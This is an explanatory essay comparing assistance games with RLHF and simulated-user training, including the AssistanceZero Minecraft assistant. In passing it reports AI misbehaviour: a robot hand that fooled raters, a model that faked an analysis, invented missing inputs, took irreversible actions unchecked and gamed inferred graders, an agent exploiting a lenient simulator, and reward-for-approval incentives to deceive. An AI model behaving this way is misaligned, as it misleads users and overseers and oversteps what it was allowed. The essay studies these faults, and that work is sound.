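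RLHF does begin with a hidden goal. Casper and colleagues assume a person whose wishes fit some reward function $r_H$, and the formula for $P$ is a crude human model. But the language model's reward comes from the estimate $\hat r$, not from $r_H$. They cite a robot hand trained to grasp an object by raters who saw only a flat picture of the scene. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object, because they could not tell this from moving towards it. In an assistance game, the hand would have received no reward for this, because its reward would have depended on $r_H$.

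Raters judge conversations but take no further part in them, so they aren't second players either. OpenAI reported that roughly half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and it selected raters for agreement with its researchers, so the scores reflect what this group thinks of replies to other people's requests. Laidlaw and colleagues add that the two conversations in a comparison differ only in the assistant's last message, so the training signal doesn't include what the user would have said next. The fitted $\hat r$ also gives each reply a single number, which doesn't represent uncertainty about what this particular user wanted, so RLHF fails the uncertainty test too.

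### Written principles and checkable answers

By 2026 human preferences were only part of what laboratories trained with. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, that post-training aims at an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution, a public document setting out how Claude should behave. In 2022 the company had published constitutional AI, a method of training on written principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own replies against a principle, and then a model, instead of a human rater, picks the better of two replies. Those picks are used to train a reward model, and the rest works as in RLHF. In describing how it trained Opus 5, Anthropic does not say whether it still follows that procedure.

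AI feedback changes who compares the replies, but not the structure of the training. Developers can include a principle that the model should consider what the user probably means, which may produce behaviour that looks like uncertainty, but the reward still comes from a judgement of the reply. Anthropic also still uses crowd workers to select preferred replies, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning.

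Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark is a bigger departure. The model works on a maths problem, a puzzle or a piece of software to repair, sometimes for many steps, and earns reward if the answer matches or the tests pass, whether or not anyone likes the result. Anthropic's review of Opus 5's behaviour during training gives some idea of the scale. It used another Claude model to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase, which came from thousands of training environments. Many of the faults it found involved maths problems and code, which are the easiest tasks to mark this way.

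In an ordinary coding environment, the answer key is hidden from the model, much like the goal in an assistance game, but the model gets only the task description and can't learn more from a user. If the description is ambiguous, the model can only guess, and it isn't penalized for guessing wrong. On a question with four options and one mark for the right one, a blind guess earns 0.25 marks on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0.

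Anthropic found behaviour that one would expect from such scoring, although this does not establish the cause. In one episode, the task was a multiple-choice puzzle about a folded cube. The model's private reasoning only recalled that the usual answer was B, and its reply gave B with an analysis it had never carried out. Anthropic also reports that the model sometimes invented missing inputs instead of pointing out that they were missing, took irreversible actions without checking with the user, and tried to satisfy the grading criteria it had inferred instead of doing the task. An assistance game rewards the assistant for inferring θ from scattered cues about the person. In these episodes, the model used cues to infer the criteria of a grader that only stands in for the person.

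In one training episode, Claude had built a command-line feature, and the user asked for several explanations of how it worked. While preparing an explanation, Claude found a bug. In its reasoning, it weighed asking whether to fix the bug against simply fixing it. It then changed the code, added six tests, told the user and offered to undo everything. The episode earned no reward. Anthropic doesn't explain why, so this may or may not have been a penalty for failing to ask. The episode shows that some of the training consists of sessions with several user turns, which is the part of the recipe that could most easily become an assistance game.

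### Training against simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how an assistance game for a chatbot could use a simulated user, a language model that plays the part of the person. The chat messages are the actions, and the conversation so far is the state. θ comes from a large collection of written task descriptions. The simulated user reads a description and acts as someone who wants that task done. A second language model reads the same description and judges at the end whether the assistant did it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still score badly, because the judge knows the task. This design would pass the hidden-goal and second-player tests, and it would give the assistant a reason to ask questions whenever a task took more than a message or two to explain.

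Researchers have since built much of this, mostly under other names. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes two examples from 2025. SWEET-RL trains agents to collaborate with a simulated human, and UserRL trains agents in various environments with simulated users. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) lists travel planning, persuasion and finding out what a user intends among UserRL's environments. UserRL's designers tried rewards for single turns and for whole conversations, and the best combination let a mid-sized open model beat proprietary ones. Tests with real people confirmed the result.

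The mathematics has converged too. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator on real dialogues between people and agents, freezes it, and then trains the agent to maximise

$$J(\pi; u) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_{\pi,u}(\cdot \mid c)}\left[R(c, \tau)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $u$ the frozen simulator, $c$ the task and $\tau$ the whole conversation. Put θ for $c$ and $\pi^H$ for $u$, and this is the assistant's best response to a fixed human model, the same simplification that Laidlaw and colleagues use. The match is complete only if the agent cannot see $c$.

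*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes agents trained on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent with software tools serves a customer. A frozen DeepSeek model plays the customer. It fills in several fields at each turn, including its strategy, but the agent sees only the words addressed to it. The customer can be vague or, unlike the person in the 2016 game, change its mind, though the list of strategies marks both as rare.

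Training with a simulated user can also teach an agent to ask generic questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user follows a hidden instruction, and the agent earns reward for the information it draws out. The first simulator was too cooperative. It answered questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of the instruction, so the agent soon learned to ask little else. The remedy was to train with a stricter simulator and keep the ordinary one for testing.

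That set-up had two faults. It rewarded the agent for information as such, which an assistance game does not do. It also used a bad human model, which answered vague questions in full. The second fault would carry over to an assistance game, because asking vague questions would be a sensible policy if the person really did answer that way.

Making the simulated user harder to deal with doesn't automatically help. *Not Every User Says It All* varies only how much of the user's reply reaches the agent. None of the training schedules that withheld information worked better for weak users, who say less, than training with strong users did.

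Other researchers train models directly to ask clarifying questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) takes complete mathematical and medical exam questions, removes details or adds misleading claims, and lets the model ask for what it needs. A judge scores the final answer and records which items on a checklist the model's questions covered. The model lacks a fact about the problem, such as a patient's symptom, but the person clearly wants the right answer, so the training involves hardly any uncertainty about goals.

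*GTAlign* (2025) has the model write out a table of payoffs to itself and to the user before it replies, then choose the reply with the largest sum. In the training prompt's example, the user asks an unclear question. Answering it and adding one follow-up question has a total payoff of 4.1, compared with 3.8 for just answering and 2.5 for only asking a question. Unlike an assistance game, in which the model and the user share one set of interests, this method gives each its own.

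*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) builds simulators that model both what a user says and how the user evaluates the assistant. It trains them on logs of real conversations, starting from Google's Gemma 3 models, and uses the hidden evaluations as a reward signal for the assistant. This makes the user a second player, but the assistant is still rewarded for approval, so deceiving the user could still raise its reward.

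The table shows how these methods fare on the three tests. It includes *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which builds explicitly on the 2016 paper and defines a "conversational assistance game".

| Method | Hidden goal | Second player | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* | Yes | Yes | Only as far as it helps with the task |
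| *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* | Partly: reward for learning about the goal | Yes | Yes, rewarded directly |
| *When and What to Ask* | Partly: hidden facts, known goal | Partly: answers questions | About the facts |
| *GTAlign* | No | No: only a table of payoffs | About whether the question is clear |
| *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* | No: reward for satisfaction | Yes | Only as far as it pleases the user |
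| *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All of these are research methods, and a published method is not evidence that any company has used it on a product.

### What the companies disclose

If a laboratory did train this way, its system card might well not mention it. In its description of the training process, the Opus 5 card has one sentence on how Anthropic turned the pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic also does not say whether the user in the bug-fixing episode was a person or a simulator, or whether that user had a goal that Claude could not see. If the user was a simulator with a hidden task, and the reward depended on that task, Opus 5 would pass two of the three tests. Nothing in Anthropic's account shows that it adopted the idea, but the account does not rule it out.

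Anthropic is much more open about its use of simulated conversations in testing than in training. Its automated audit runs about 3,200 sessions per model, in which an investigator model works from a list of some 1,600 scenarios and a separate model scores the results. For the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports about 4,100 simulated sessions, which another model reviewed for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and false claims to have finished a task. The company therefore already has a model to play the other party and a model to judge, the main parts of the set-up that Laidlaw and colleagues describe. But the investigator is meant to expose faults and has no task that it needs help with, and testing does not change the model's weights. Anthropic also says that, except where it notes otherwise, these evaluations do not share tooling, prompts or detailed scenarios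 with training. The audit is therefore poor evidence about how it trains.

Observing the product doesn't reliably show the effects of training either. A user who notices that Claude asks good questions in the app may be seeing the effect of its system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic puts before every conversation there. Anthropic explains in *System Prompts* that these instructions encourage certain behaviours in its apps and do not apply to developers who use the model through its programming interface. A fair test of training's effects would have to leave the prompt out.

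The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), rates what the company disclosed about its Claude 4 models. On the first 18 indicators, all about training data, Anthropic scored three points, and it answered most of the others by saying that the information was proprietary. Anthropic had once published its instructions to raters for RLHF, but CRFM gave no point for them because it was unclear whether the company still used them.

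Evidence of this kind also goes out of date quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models that month from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and any of them could have changed its training since Opus 5. For OpenAI, Google and Meta, Casper and colleagues' list settles the matter only for 2023. Anthropic's documents don't show what its competitors do, so it remains an open question whether any of those three has trained a 2025–2026 model against simulated users with hidden tasks.

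## Four explanations of the split

People who know assistance games well disagree about why the laboratories trained their assistants by other methods. One view is that the idea doesn't address the urgent question, and another is that its mathematics never led to useful results. Its supporters at Berkeley think the field dropped it too early. One could also argue that the laboratories ended up with much of what Russell asked for. Most of these views appeared in a short exchange in 2023 that began with one sentence in an essay about something else.

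### The 2023 exchange

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against calls for governments to halt AI research. One of her arguments was that alignment researchers need real systems to test ideas on, and had done poor work without them. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, she wrote, they spent their time on theory, philosophical arguments and the occasional toy experiment. As examples, she wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit devoted to theoretical AI safety, had admitted that its efforts failed, and that the core argument of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had aged badly. She also described Russell's assistance-game agenda as "now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning", citing Rohin Shah's reviews of *Human Compatible* and related papers, and comments by Alex Turner.

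Daniel Filan, who had studied at CHAI and interviewed Hadfield-Menell about CIRL, followed the links. Turner's led to a page that didn't contain the word "assistance". A comment there criticised CIRL but didn't call it irrelevant to deep learning. Shah's reviews covered a paper that trained an assistant with deep reinforcement learning in a set-up inspired by CIRL, and Filan thought such a paper would be hard to write if CIRL had nothing to do with deep learning. The closest support for the claim of irrelevance was in Shah's summary of the book, which says that Russell's proposal requires a shift in the entire way people do AI. Filan replied that building helpful chatbots out of language models also required such a shift in 2016, even though language modelling was clearly relevant to deep learning.

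Shah then rejected Belrose's reading. The line about a shift paraphrased Russell, who was objecting to fixed reward functions that programmers write by hand. Shah and his CHAI colleagues had also written a paper that used deep reinforcement learning to solve assistance games. But he no longer worked on them much, and he said it was reasonable to count him as mildly against such work.

Filan also asked Turner directly. Turner said, with moderate confidence, that he thought assistance games were mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning, and he let Filan share this. Filan disagreed; he thought people could do CIRL-type work with modern deep learning to the extent that they could do anything with it.

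So one of the two researchers Belrose cited denied the claim, and the other endorsed it only when asked, which is thin support for "widely". The word "irrelevant" also covered two different claims, one about whether deep learning can train an assistant in an assistance game and the other about whether this is a good use of a safety researcher's time. Shah had already done the first in his own paper, using a small game, but he was closer to Belrose than to Filan on the second.

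### An answer to the less pressing question

Shah splits alignment into the problem of what an AI system should do in theory and the problem of how to make it do that. Assistance games belong to the first problem, because they describe a system that behaves like an assistant rather than an agent with its own aims. Deep learning belongs to the second, so it doesn't compete with assistance games, and a developer can use it to solve one. Shah thinks the second problem is more pressing and spends most of his time on it.

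Shah had said for years that CIRL was never a plan for building an AI system. In a passage that Lawrence Chan quotes in *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic*, a collected Twitter debate, Shah wrote that "CIRL is not meant to be a blueprint for a value-aligned AI system". It was meant to clarify what people could be trying to build. Chan also recalls Shah calling CIRL "math poetry" in a comparison with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Both describe something desirable without explaining how to get it.

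His main argument is that nobody knows how to design the program that deep learning produces. Developers who build a system around explicit planning can write in a set of possible goals and a rule for updating it. Deep learning instead searches a vast number of possible programs for one that scores well. The intelligence is in the program that the search finds, so to get the safety that Russell wants, that program would itself have to consider several possible goals and narrow them down by watching people. But training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs, and many programs do the same things on those inputs while reasoning in quite different ways.

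The game of A and B illustrates this. Suppose that in every training episode the assistant's probability for the likelier option is between 0.5 and 0.9, so that asking is always best and earns 0.9. Training might produce a program that keeps a belief about the user's goal and asks questions until the expected gain from another is smaller than the penalty for asking. It might equally produce one that always asks a single question and then acts. Both earn 0.9 in every episode, so training on this reward would not favor the first. Now suppose a user wants one of four equally likely things, and each question can only halve the possibilities. The first program asks twice and earns $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. The second asks once, guesses between the two things left, and earns $-0.1$ on average. Developers could add four-way requests to the training set, but the same doubt would apply to whatever they left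 out. Shah concludes that anyone who tries to close this gap ends up reinventing the work that other alignment researchers already do.

He also has a more practical reason. The methods he associates with assistance games need an explicit probability distribution over a very large space of possible rewards. Researchers have no great techniques for that, and he expects them to reach human-level AI before they find any.

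All this depends on a forecast of how advanced AI will be built. Shah has said he would be excited about assistance games if advanced AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search. In a discussion with Richard Ngo, who designed a well-known introductory course on AI safety, Shah said that if he shared Russell's expectations and had to choose an existing agenda, he would choose assistance games. The worry that a small error in the human model might be disastrous would not, by itself, have stopped him from wanting a large part of the field to work on them.

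Shah's argument explains why a safety researcher would move on from assistance games. It explains much less about what the companies did, because it applies equally to RLHF. Training on ratings doesn't ensure that the learned program will pursue what the rater wanted. A company choosing between two training methods with the same gap would choose on other grounds, such as cost and product quality.

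### A formalism that led nowhere

Chan came to his view by working on the subject. In the summer of 2017 he was an intern at CHAI, and Hadfield-Menell suggested that he study people who do not yet know their own preferences. Someone who has never eaten durian, for instance, has to taste it to learn whether they like it. In CIRL the robot needs only a probability for each possible θ, but in Chan's version the hidden quantity is what the person has learned so far, so the robot needs a belief about the person's beliefs. The standard POMDP solvers of the time scaled very badly on problems like this, so he instead trained a recurrent neural network, which has a memory, with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and let it track the belief implicitly.

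The paper took 19 months to appear. Reviewers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, asked what the takeaways were and whether there were theorems to support them. Chan narrowed the problem to the choice between slot machines in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, added theory, and published the paper in 2019 at a smaller conference on human–robot interaction.

In a 2026 post-mortem, he writes that AI safety researchers largely did not build on this work. By 2022, RLHF was the default in AI. He considers it a much cruder form of what CIRL and his own paper had proposed, since no person acts alongside the AI and nothing represents the person's uncertainty about their own preferences. He thinks assistance games never gained much traction because they were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings, and because they were not very fruitful as theory. He says researchers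 had good reason to largely abandon the formal study of reward learning.

The second half of the post-mortem, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* (2026), shows what he means by unfruitful. He still thinks his main theorem matters. Under that theorem, a robot that ignores the fact that a person is still learning may prevent them from ever finding out what they like, so the outcome stays bad however long the two play. But the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and he sees no obvious way to turn the theorem into an algorithm. The experiments avoided this problem by letting the network find a solution by brute force. He would now replace most of the other theorems, and much of the space given to experiments, with one simple application to data from real people.

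Better hardware and algorithms could address Chan's complaint that the problem is hard, but not the complaint that the theory has too few consequences to be interesting.

*Is CIRL a promising agenda*, an undated question-and-answer page, discusses Ngo's more specific objection that finding an update rule which converges on a desirable goal is "just a reframing of the problem of specifying a desirable goal". In an assistance game that rule is Bayes' theorem, and everything specific to humans is in the human model, which the designer still has to supply. One contributor, who likes CIRL but considers it a first step, agrees that nobody has a satisfactory human model and adds that the inference becomes impractical as the environment gets larger and runs for longer.

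Shah has compared CIRL to the rocket equation, arguing that somebody who wants to go to the Moon should be excited to discover the equation even though 99% of the work still lies ahead. Ngo was not persuaded because he thought the rocket equation accounted for significantly more than 5% of the conceptual work of reaching the Moon, while CIRL accounted for less than 5%, and probably less than 1%, of the conceptual work of solving alignment.

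Hadfield-Menell thinks critics like these are judging something he never offered. In *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic*, about ten years after the CIRL paper, he calls CIRL "a language for analyzing properties of alignment solutions, not a solution itself". In his view, the framework's lesson is that anyone who proposes an alignment method should be able to explain how the system keeps an appropriate degree of uncertainty about its goal. He would have welcomed the reply that uncertainty about goals is important but not enough, followed by a lot of work on it. Instead, he says, critics used the framework to argue that his research was a dead end. As a result, alignment research has remained strangely cut off from the theory of acting well on partial information.

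Oliver Habryka, who runs the alignment and rationality forum LessWrong, thinks CIRL instead received far more attention than it deserved. He counts more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about it on the forum, and five or more researchers who worked on it full-time for years. He also thinks critics were right to respond to Russell, who has a much larger audience than Hadfield-Menell and described CIRL as a new framework for developing AI.

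Chan takes a position between them. He says that Hadfield-Menell explained the intended use to him when they met in about 2017, and Chan regrets never writing it up. He guesses that the median LessWrong commentator had not read the paper. When Shah and others at CHAI compared assistance with reward learning, machine learning reviewers similarly mistook their framework for a new algorithm and judged it harshly. Even inside CHAI, some papers used CIRL as an algorithm, and Russell's public claims were unusual there. Chan reports that in an informal survey by a doctoral student at the centre, two-thirds sided more with Yudkowsky than with Russell in their debate about assistance games.

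Chan estimates that someone like him could have improved the discussion considerably with about 25 hours of work, by using CIRL to analyse the alignment methods its critics favoured. This weakens his own verdict a little. If CIRL is a language, the way to test whether it is fruitful is to describe other people's methods in it, and by Chan's account its supporters largely didn't do this. But its inventors' closest colleagues had ten years to use it for this purpose and did not, so it was probably not very inviting.

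Turner's "mostly irrelevant" is the bluntest version of this second explanation, but the exchange includes no reasons for it. A commenter in the debate with Hadfield-Menell argued that CIRL is of limited use because developers don't train frontier models that way. That may be a sensible reason to fund other work, but it cannot explain why developers chose other methods.

### A contender that the field dropped too early

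Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the lack of results to neglect. A 2024 workshop version of their paper called assistance games a promising alternative to RLHF, and in 2025 they asked why such a promising method had been studied so little. They answer that researchers had largely dismissed it for anything complex because of "seemingly insurmountable challenges", and they name two.

The first explanation is computational difficulty, because theorists have considered POMDPs intractable since the 1980s. The second is that assistance games, unlike RLHF, need a model of how people respond to the assistant. Earlier researchers mostly simulated people using planning or reinforcement learning, and these simulated people can behave quite unlike real ones.

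On this account, the toy examples reflect the tools available at the time. Earlier games had fewer than 20 possible goals and were typically set in small grids where players collected things like lemons or gemstones. Laidlaw and colleagues say they have overcome both obstacles in a version of Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

They also argue that the faults of RLHF are good reasons to return to assistance games. Besides the incentives to deceive raters and to guess instead of asking, they discuss code-completion tools. When a task is ambiguous, they say, GitHub's Copilot cannot ask what the programmer meant. It also predicts what the programmer would have typed, whereas a good collaborator would do the part that the programmer isn't doing. They would train a coding assistant on tests that the simulated user cannot see. The assistant would then have a reason to look for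 bugs the user had missed, because the tests would still catch them.

Russell's case for assistance games has narrowed. In his 2022 essay, he predicted that fixed objectives would become steadily less workable as AI moved into the real world, and argued that machines uncertain about their objectives would be more robust, easier to control and more deferential. The 2025 paper, which he co-wrote, focuses on assistants that help people more and have less reason to deceive them. In its impact statement, Laidlaw and colleagues cite his 2019 book for the earlier argument that assistance games could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI.

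The narrower case is the better one to put to a company, since it promises a better product. But if assistance games really make better assistants, a laboratory could have gained from trying them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all hired people from CHAI, and they have far more computing power than a university. Laidlaw and colleagues can answer that nobody had shown the method working at scale until they did, so a laboratory had little reason to try it while RLHF was improving its products. This is plausible, but their explanation then depends heavily on how good their demonstration is, and nobody could expect the laboratories to have reacted before 2025.

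### The same destination by another road

The three explanations so far assume that the laboratories' approach differed from assistance games. In the 2023 exchange Shah suggested that it did not differ very much. Russell had asked AI researchers to stop writing down fixed reward functions, and Shah pointed out that RLHF had changed that practice dramatically. He added that a lot of the early work on RLHF was done at CHAI, so the change reflected well on Russell. He also said that ChatGPT, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) were very much like the assistants that the theory describes. He counted this resemblance as a clear predictive success, although he doubted that CHAI's work on CIRL had done much to cause it.

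The case looks better given the state of AI when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote their paper. Chan recalls that the most impressive systems then were programs such as AlphaGo, which learned to win at Go. Such a program has one objective, chosen by its makers, and requires no information about what people want. Someone extrapolating from it might well have expected the first powerful general systems to pursue fixed goals too. Instead, the products that became popular wait for a request and accept corrections halfway through a task. Their makers get much of the training signal from human judgements, which roughly fits Russell's third principle, since judging is a kind of behaviour.

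Chan similarly describes two plans that he considers not that far apart. The first was a naive plan from the mid-2010s to run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI on the result. The second arose in 2022, when language models became good enough to imitate human writing. It was to ask a model trained on the internet to predict what people want, and then fine-tune a model to maximise the prediction.

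Shah and Chan read the same history in opposite ways. Both say that learning from human preferences became standard, but Shah sees this as the change Russell wanted, while Chan sees a crude substitute that lacks the second player and the uncertainty. They disagree because they define the agenda differently. Much of it was adopted if its core is the criticism of fixed objectives and the aim of building assistants, but Chan is right if its core is the two-player game. Any company that wanted to sell a general-purpose AI would probably have made it helpful and responsive to requests, even without a theory recommending it.

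### Where the explanations part

The explanations can be partly true together, and Shah himself holds two of them. They come into conflict over three questions.

The first test of these explanations is whether anyone can solve assistance games outside toy problems. If someone did so convincingly, Chan's claim that they are too hard to apply would no longer hold, and the neglect that Laidlaw and colleagues describe would look like a mistake. If attempts failed, Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation would have little support. Shah's explanation would hold up either way, because he accepts that deep learning can solve such games but doubts that this settles what the learned program is like.

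It is unclear whether solving an assistance game would make an AI safer. Russell expects an AI that is uncertain about human preferences to defer to people, and Laidlaw and colleagues expect less deception once the reward no longer depends on what a rater can see. If Shah is right about learned programs, and Ngo about the human model, a system could earn a high reward in the game without deferring to people or being less deceptive. A company's only reason to change its methods would then be to improve its product.

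Finally, the agenda may have reached the laboratories in another form. If people, papers or methods from CHAI shaped how the companies trained their assistants, the agenda had more influence than their published methods suggest, since those leave out the two-player game. If the resemblance arose independently, Shah's prediction was still correct, but this would not be a case of an idea spreading.

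## Can assistance games be solved outside toy problems?

The largest assistance game tackled so far is building houses in Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that built about a quarter of each house without seeing the plans, and real players found it useful. This is a big advance over games with ten goals or fewer. It is much weaker evidence that the approach works for chatbots, on which several groups have since tried similar training with simulated users.

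### Why exact solutions fail

Any assistance game reduces to a POMDP, but the POMDP grows very quickly with the number of possible goals. An exact algorithm needs a plan for every belief the assistant might hold, in every state of the world. Even if it rounds each probability to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible beliefs with two goals, 92,378 with ten, and about 20 million with twenty. Good solvers skip beliefs that play cannot reach, but they run into the same problem with more goals.

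The number of joint plans grows too. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues count them for a game with one move each. The person sees one of $N$ goals and picks one of $M_H$ actions, and the assistant sees that action and picks one of its own $M_A$ actions. The number of possible pairs of policies is

$$M_H^{N} \cdot M_A^{M_H}.$$

With four actions each, this comes to 4,096 pairs for two goals, 268 million for ten and about 280 trillion for twenty.

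If the designer fixes a model of the human in advance, the person's actions no longer have to be planned. Laidlaw and colleagues, following a 2020 result by Shah and colleagues, call the remaining problem an assistance POMDP. In the cooking game, this cuts the choices at each step from 64 to 4, or from four million to 4 with ten recipes. It doesn't reduce the number of possible beliefs, though, and the simulated person adapts to the assistant only if the designer builds that into the model.

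### From planners to neural networks

The assistance games researchers solved before 2025 had so few possible goals that designers could list them, keep a probability for each and update it after every move. According to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, an algorithm that uses the person's knowledge of the goal exponentially reduces computation. But planning over beliefs is still too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone waits.

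Teaching makes the planning harder. In the pedagogic and pragmatic solutions that Fernández Fisac and colleagues worked out, each player's rule depends on the other's, so the algorithm has to find two rules that are consistent with each other at every belief the robot could reach.

In the assistive bandit, Chan and colleagues' 2019 game about a person who is still learning their own tastes, the hidden information keeps growing. Suppose there are three slot machines that each pay 1 or 0, and the robot has pulled each one ten times. Only the person saw the payoffs. Each machine could have paid out anywhere from 0 to 10 times, so the person could have seen any of $11^3 = 1{,}331$ different records, and that number grows with every pull. Chan and colleagues used a neural network in place of a POMDP solver, and it did well, but its success didn't provide a general method.

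Woodward and colleagues (2020) went further and used neural networks for both the person and the assistant, so nobody had to write down a human model or a rule for updating beliefs. The drawback is that two networks that learn together may settle on signals that no human would think of using.

### A game with more goals than anyone could list

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a game with realistic goals that a university could still afford to run. Their game uses a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The person and the assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives more than 20,000 possible actions, though few are allowed at any moment. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the grid and what the person does.

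The goals are houses that people built for an earlier dataset, and the researchers used separate houses for training and testing. They estimate that the assistant might in principle have to consider over $10^{400}$ possible goals. But real houses have walls, roofs and foundations, so an assistant that has seen many of them can rule out almost all of those possibilities before it starts. This makes the game easier than the number suggests, though human goals in general have similar structure.

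Let $d(s, \theta)$ be the smallest number of blocks that the players would have to place or break to turn the grid $s$ into the house $\theta$. The shared reward for a step that changes the grid from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta),$$

so a correct move earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, which would punish correct moves.) If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability $p$, placing it is worth $2p - 1$ on average, the same formula as for guessing in the game of A and B. Placing the block is worthwhile only if $p$ is above one half.

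This explains why ordinary reinforcement learning did so badly. The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that trains a policy to repeat actions that earned more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build houses when the goal was visible, but when it was hidden, most of the policy's early moves were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The reward also depended on the simulated person's moves, which made it hard to tell which of the policy's own moves had helped.

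| Assistant | House completed | Person's place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| As above, with reward only for its own moves | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| As above, with a bonus for correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

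These are averages over 1,000 test games with a simulated person. The versions of PPO that built 3.5% and 7.2% rewarded the assistant only for its own moves. That is no longer an assistance game, because the assistant could gain by stopping the person from making any moves, which Laidlaw and colleagues note could be dangerous. Of the 21 variants of PPO listed in their appendix, only two built more than 1% of the house, and the worst did more harm than good, with a score of −14%.

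### How AssistanceZero works

The researchers suspected that PPO was failing because it had to learn to guess the goal and to act on the guess at the same time, from one noisy signal. AssistanceZero separates these two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by looking ahead through a tree of possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules, so it can work out what each move leads to. An assistant can't, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on θ.

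AssistanceZero fills both gaps with predictions. A single recurrent neural network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, or heads:

- The policy head gives a probability for each of the assistant's actions.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The reward-parameter head gives, for each location, a probability for each block type in the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

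Before each move the program simulates many possible continuations. At each step of a simulation it picks the assistant's action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result of trying $a$ so far, $\pi(a)$ is the policy head's probability, $N(a)$ counts the earlier tries and $c$ sets how much to explore. Suppose $c = 1$ and the program has run 100 simulations from this position. An action with $Q = 0.6$, $\pi = 0.7$ and 80 tries scores about 0.69. One with $Q = 0.5$, $\pi = 0.1$ and only 3 tries scores 0.75, so the program looks at that one next. It then samples the person's reply from the human-action head, computes the new grid, and estimates the reward from the reward-parameter head. When a simulation reaches a new position, the value head estimates the rest. The actions that the program tried most often become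 the improved policy.

The reward estimate is an average over all $10^{400}$ possible houses. The program can compute it using only the probabilities for the location a move changes, because the reward depends only on whether that location now matches the goal. The whole belief fits in 11,000 numbers, ten for each of 1,100 locations. Many goals can't be split up this way. For instance, whether code passes its tests is not a sum of separate scores for each line.

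After a batch of games, training adjusts the network to reduce the average over all steps of

$$\lambda_1 D(\pi^{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi) + \lambda_2 (V - G)^2 - \lambda_3 \log p(\theta) + \lambda_4 D(p \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}) - \lambda_5 \log p(a^H).$$

$D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the λs are weights. The first term pulls the policy head towards the result of the search. The second corrects the value estimate $V$ towards the reward $G$ that followed. The third and fifth train the network to predict the house and the person's actions. The fourth keeps the current prediction of the house close to the one the network made at the time, because the network otherwise overfitted to the houses it had seen most recently. In a separate comparison, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18% without this term. Without a memory, the assistant did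 not help at all.

The term $\log p(\theta)$ requires the true goal, which is available during training because the training program picks the house. AssistanceZero therefore learns to infer goals by comparing its predictions with the correct answer, as in any other prediction problem. It also learned enough from search to do without it at test time, when it still built 27% of the house.

### Choosing the simulated person

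The work described so far assumes that the assistant has a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, working alone in half the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the other half. They compared eight simulated people. Two learned only from the reward, three learned by imitating the recordings, and three used a method called piKL, which searches for rewarding moves but starts from the imitation model's predictions of what a person would do.

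| Simulated person | Error in predicting real people's moves | House built alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-only players built much faster than people and predicted human moves badly. The imitators predicted well but made small mistakes that added up, so they fell behind. piKL came close to people on both measures, partly because the researchers tried three settings of the balance between imitation and reward and picked the one whose building speed was closest to that of their human players. They also trained an assistant with each of the eight simulated people and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants, and the reward-only models produced the worst.

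### How well it did with people

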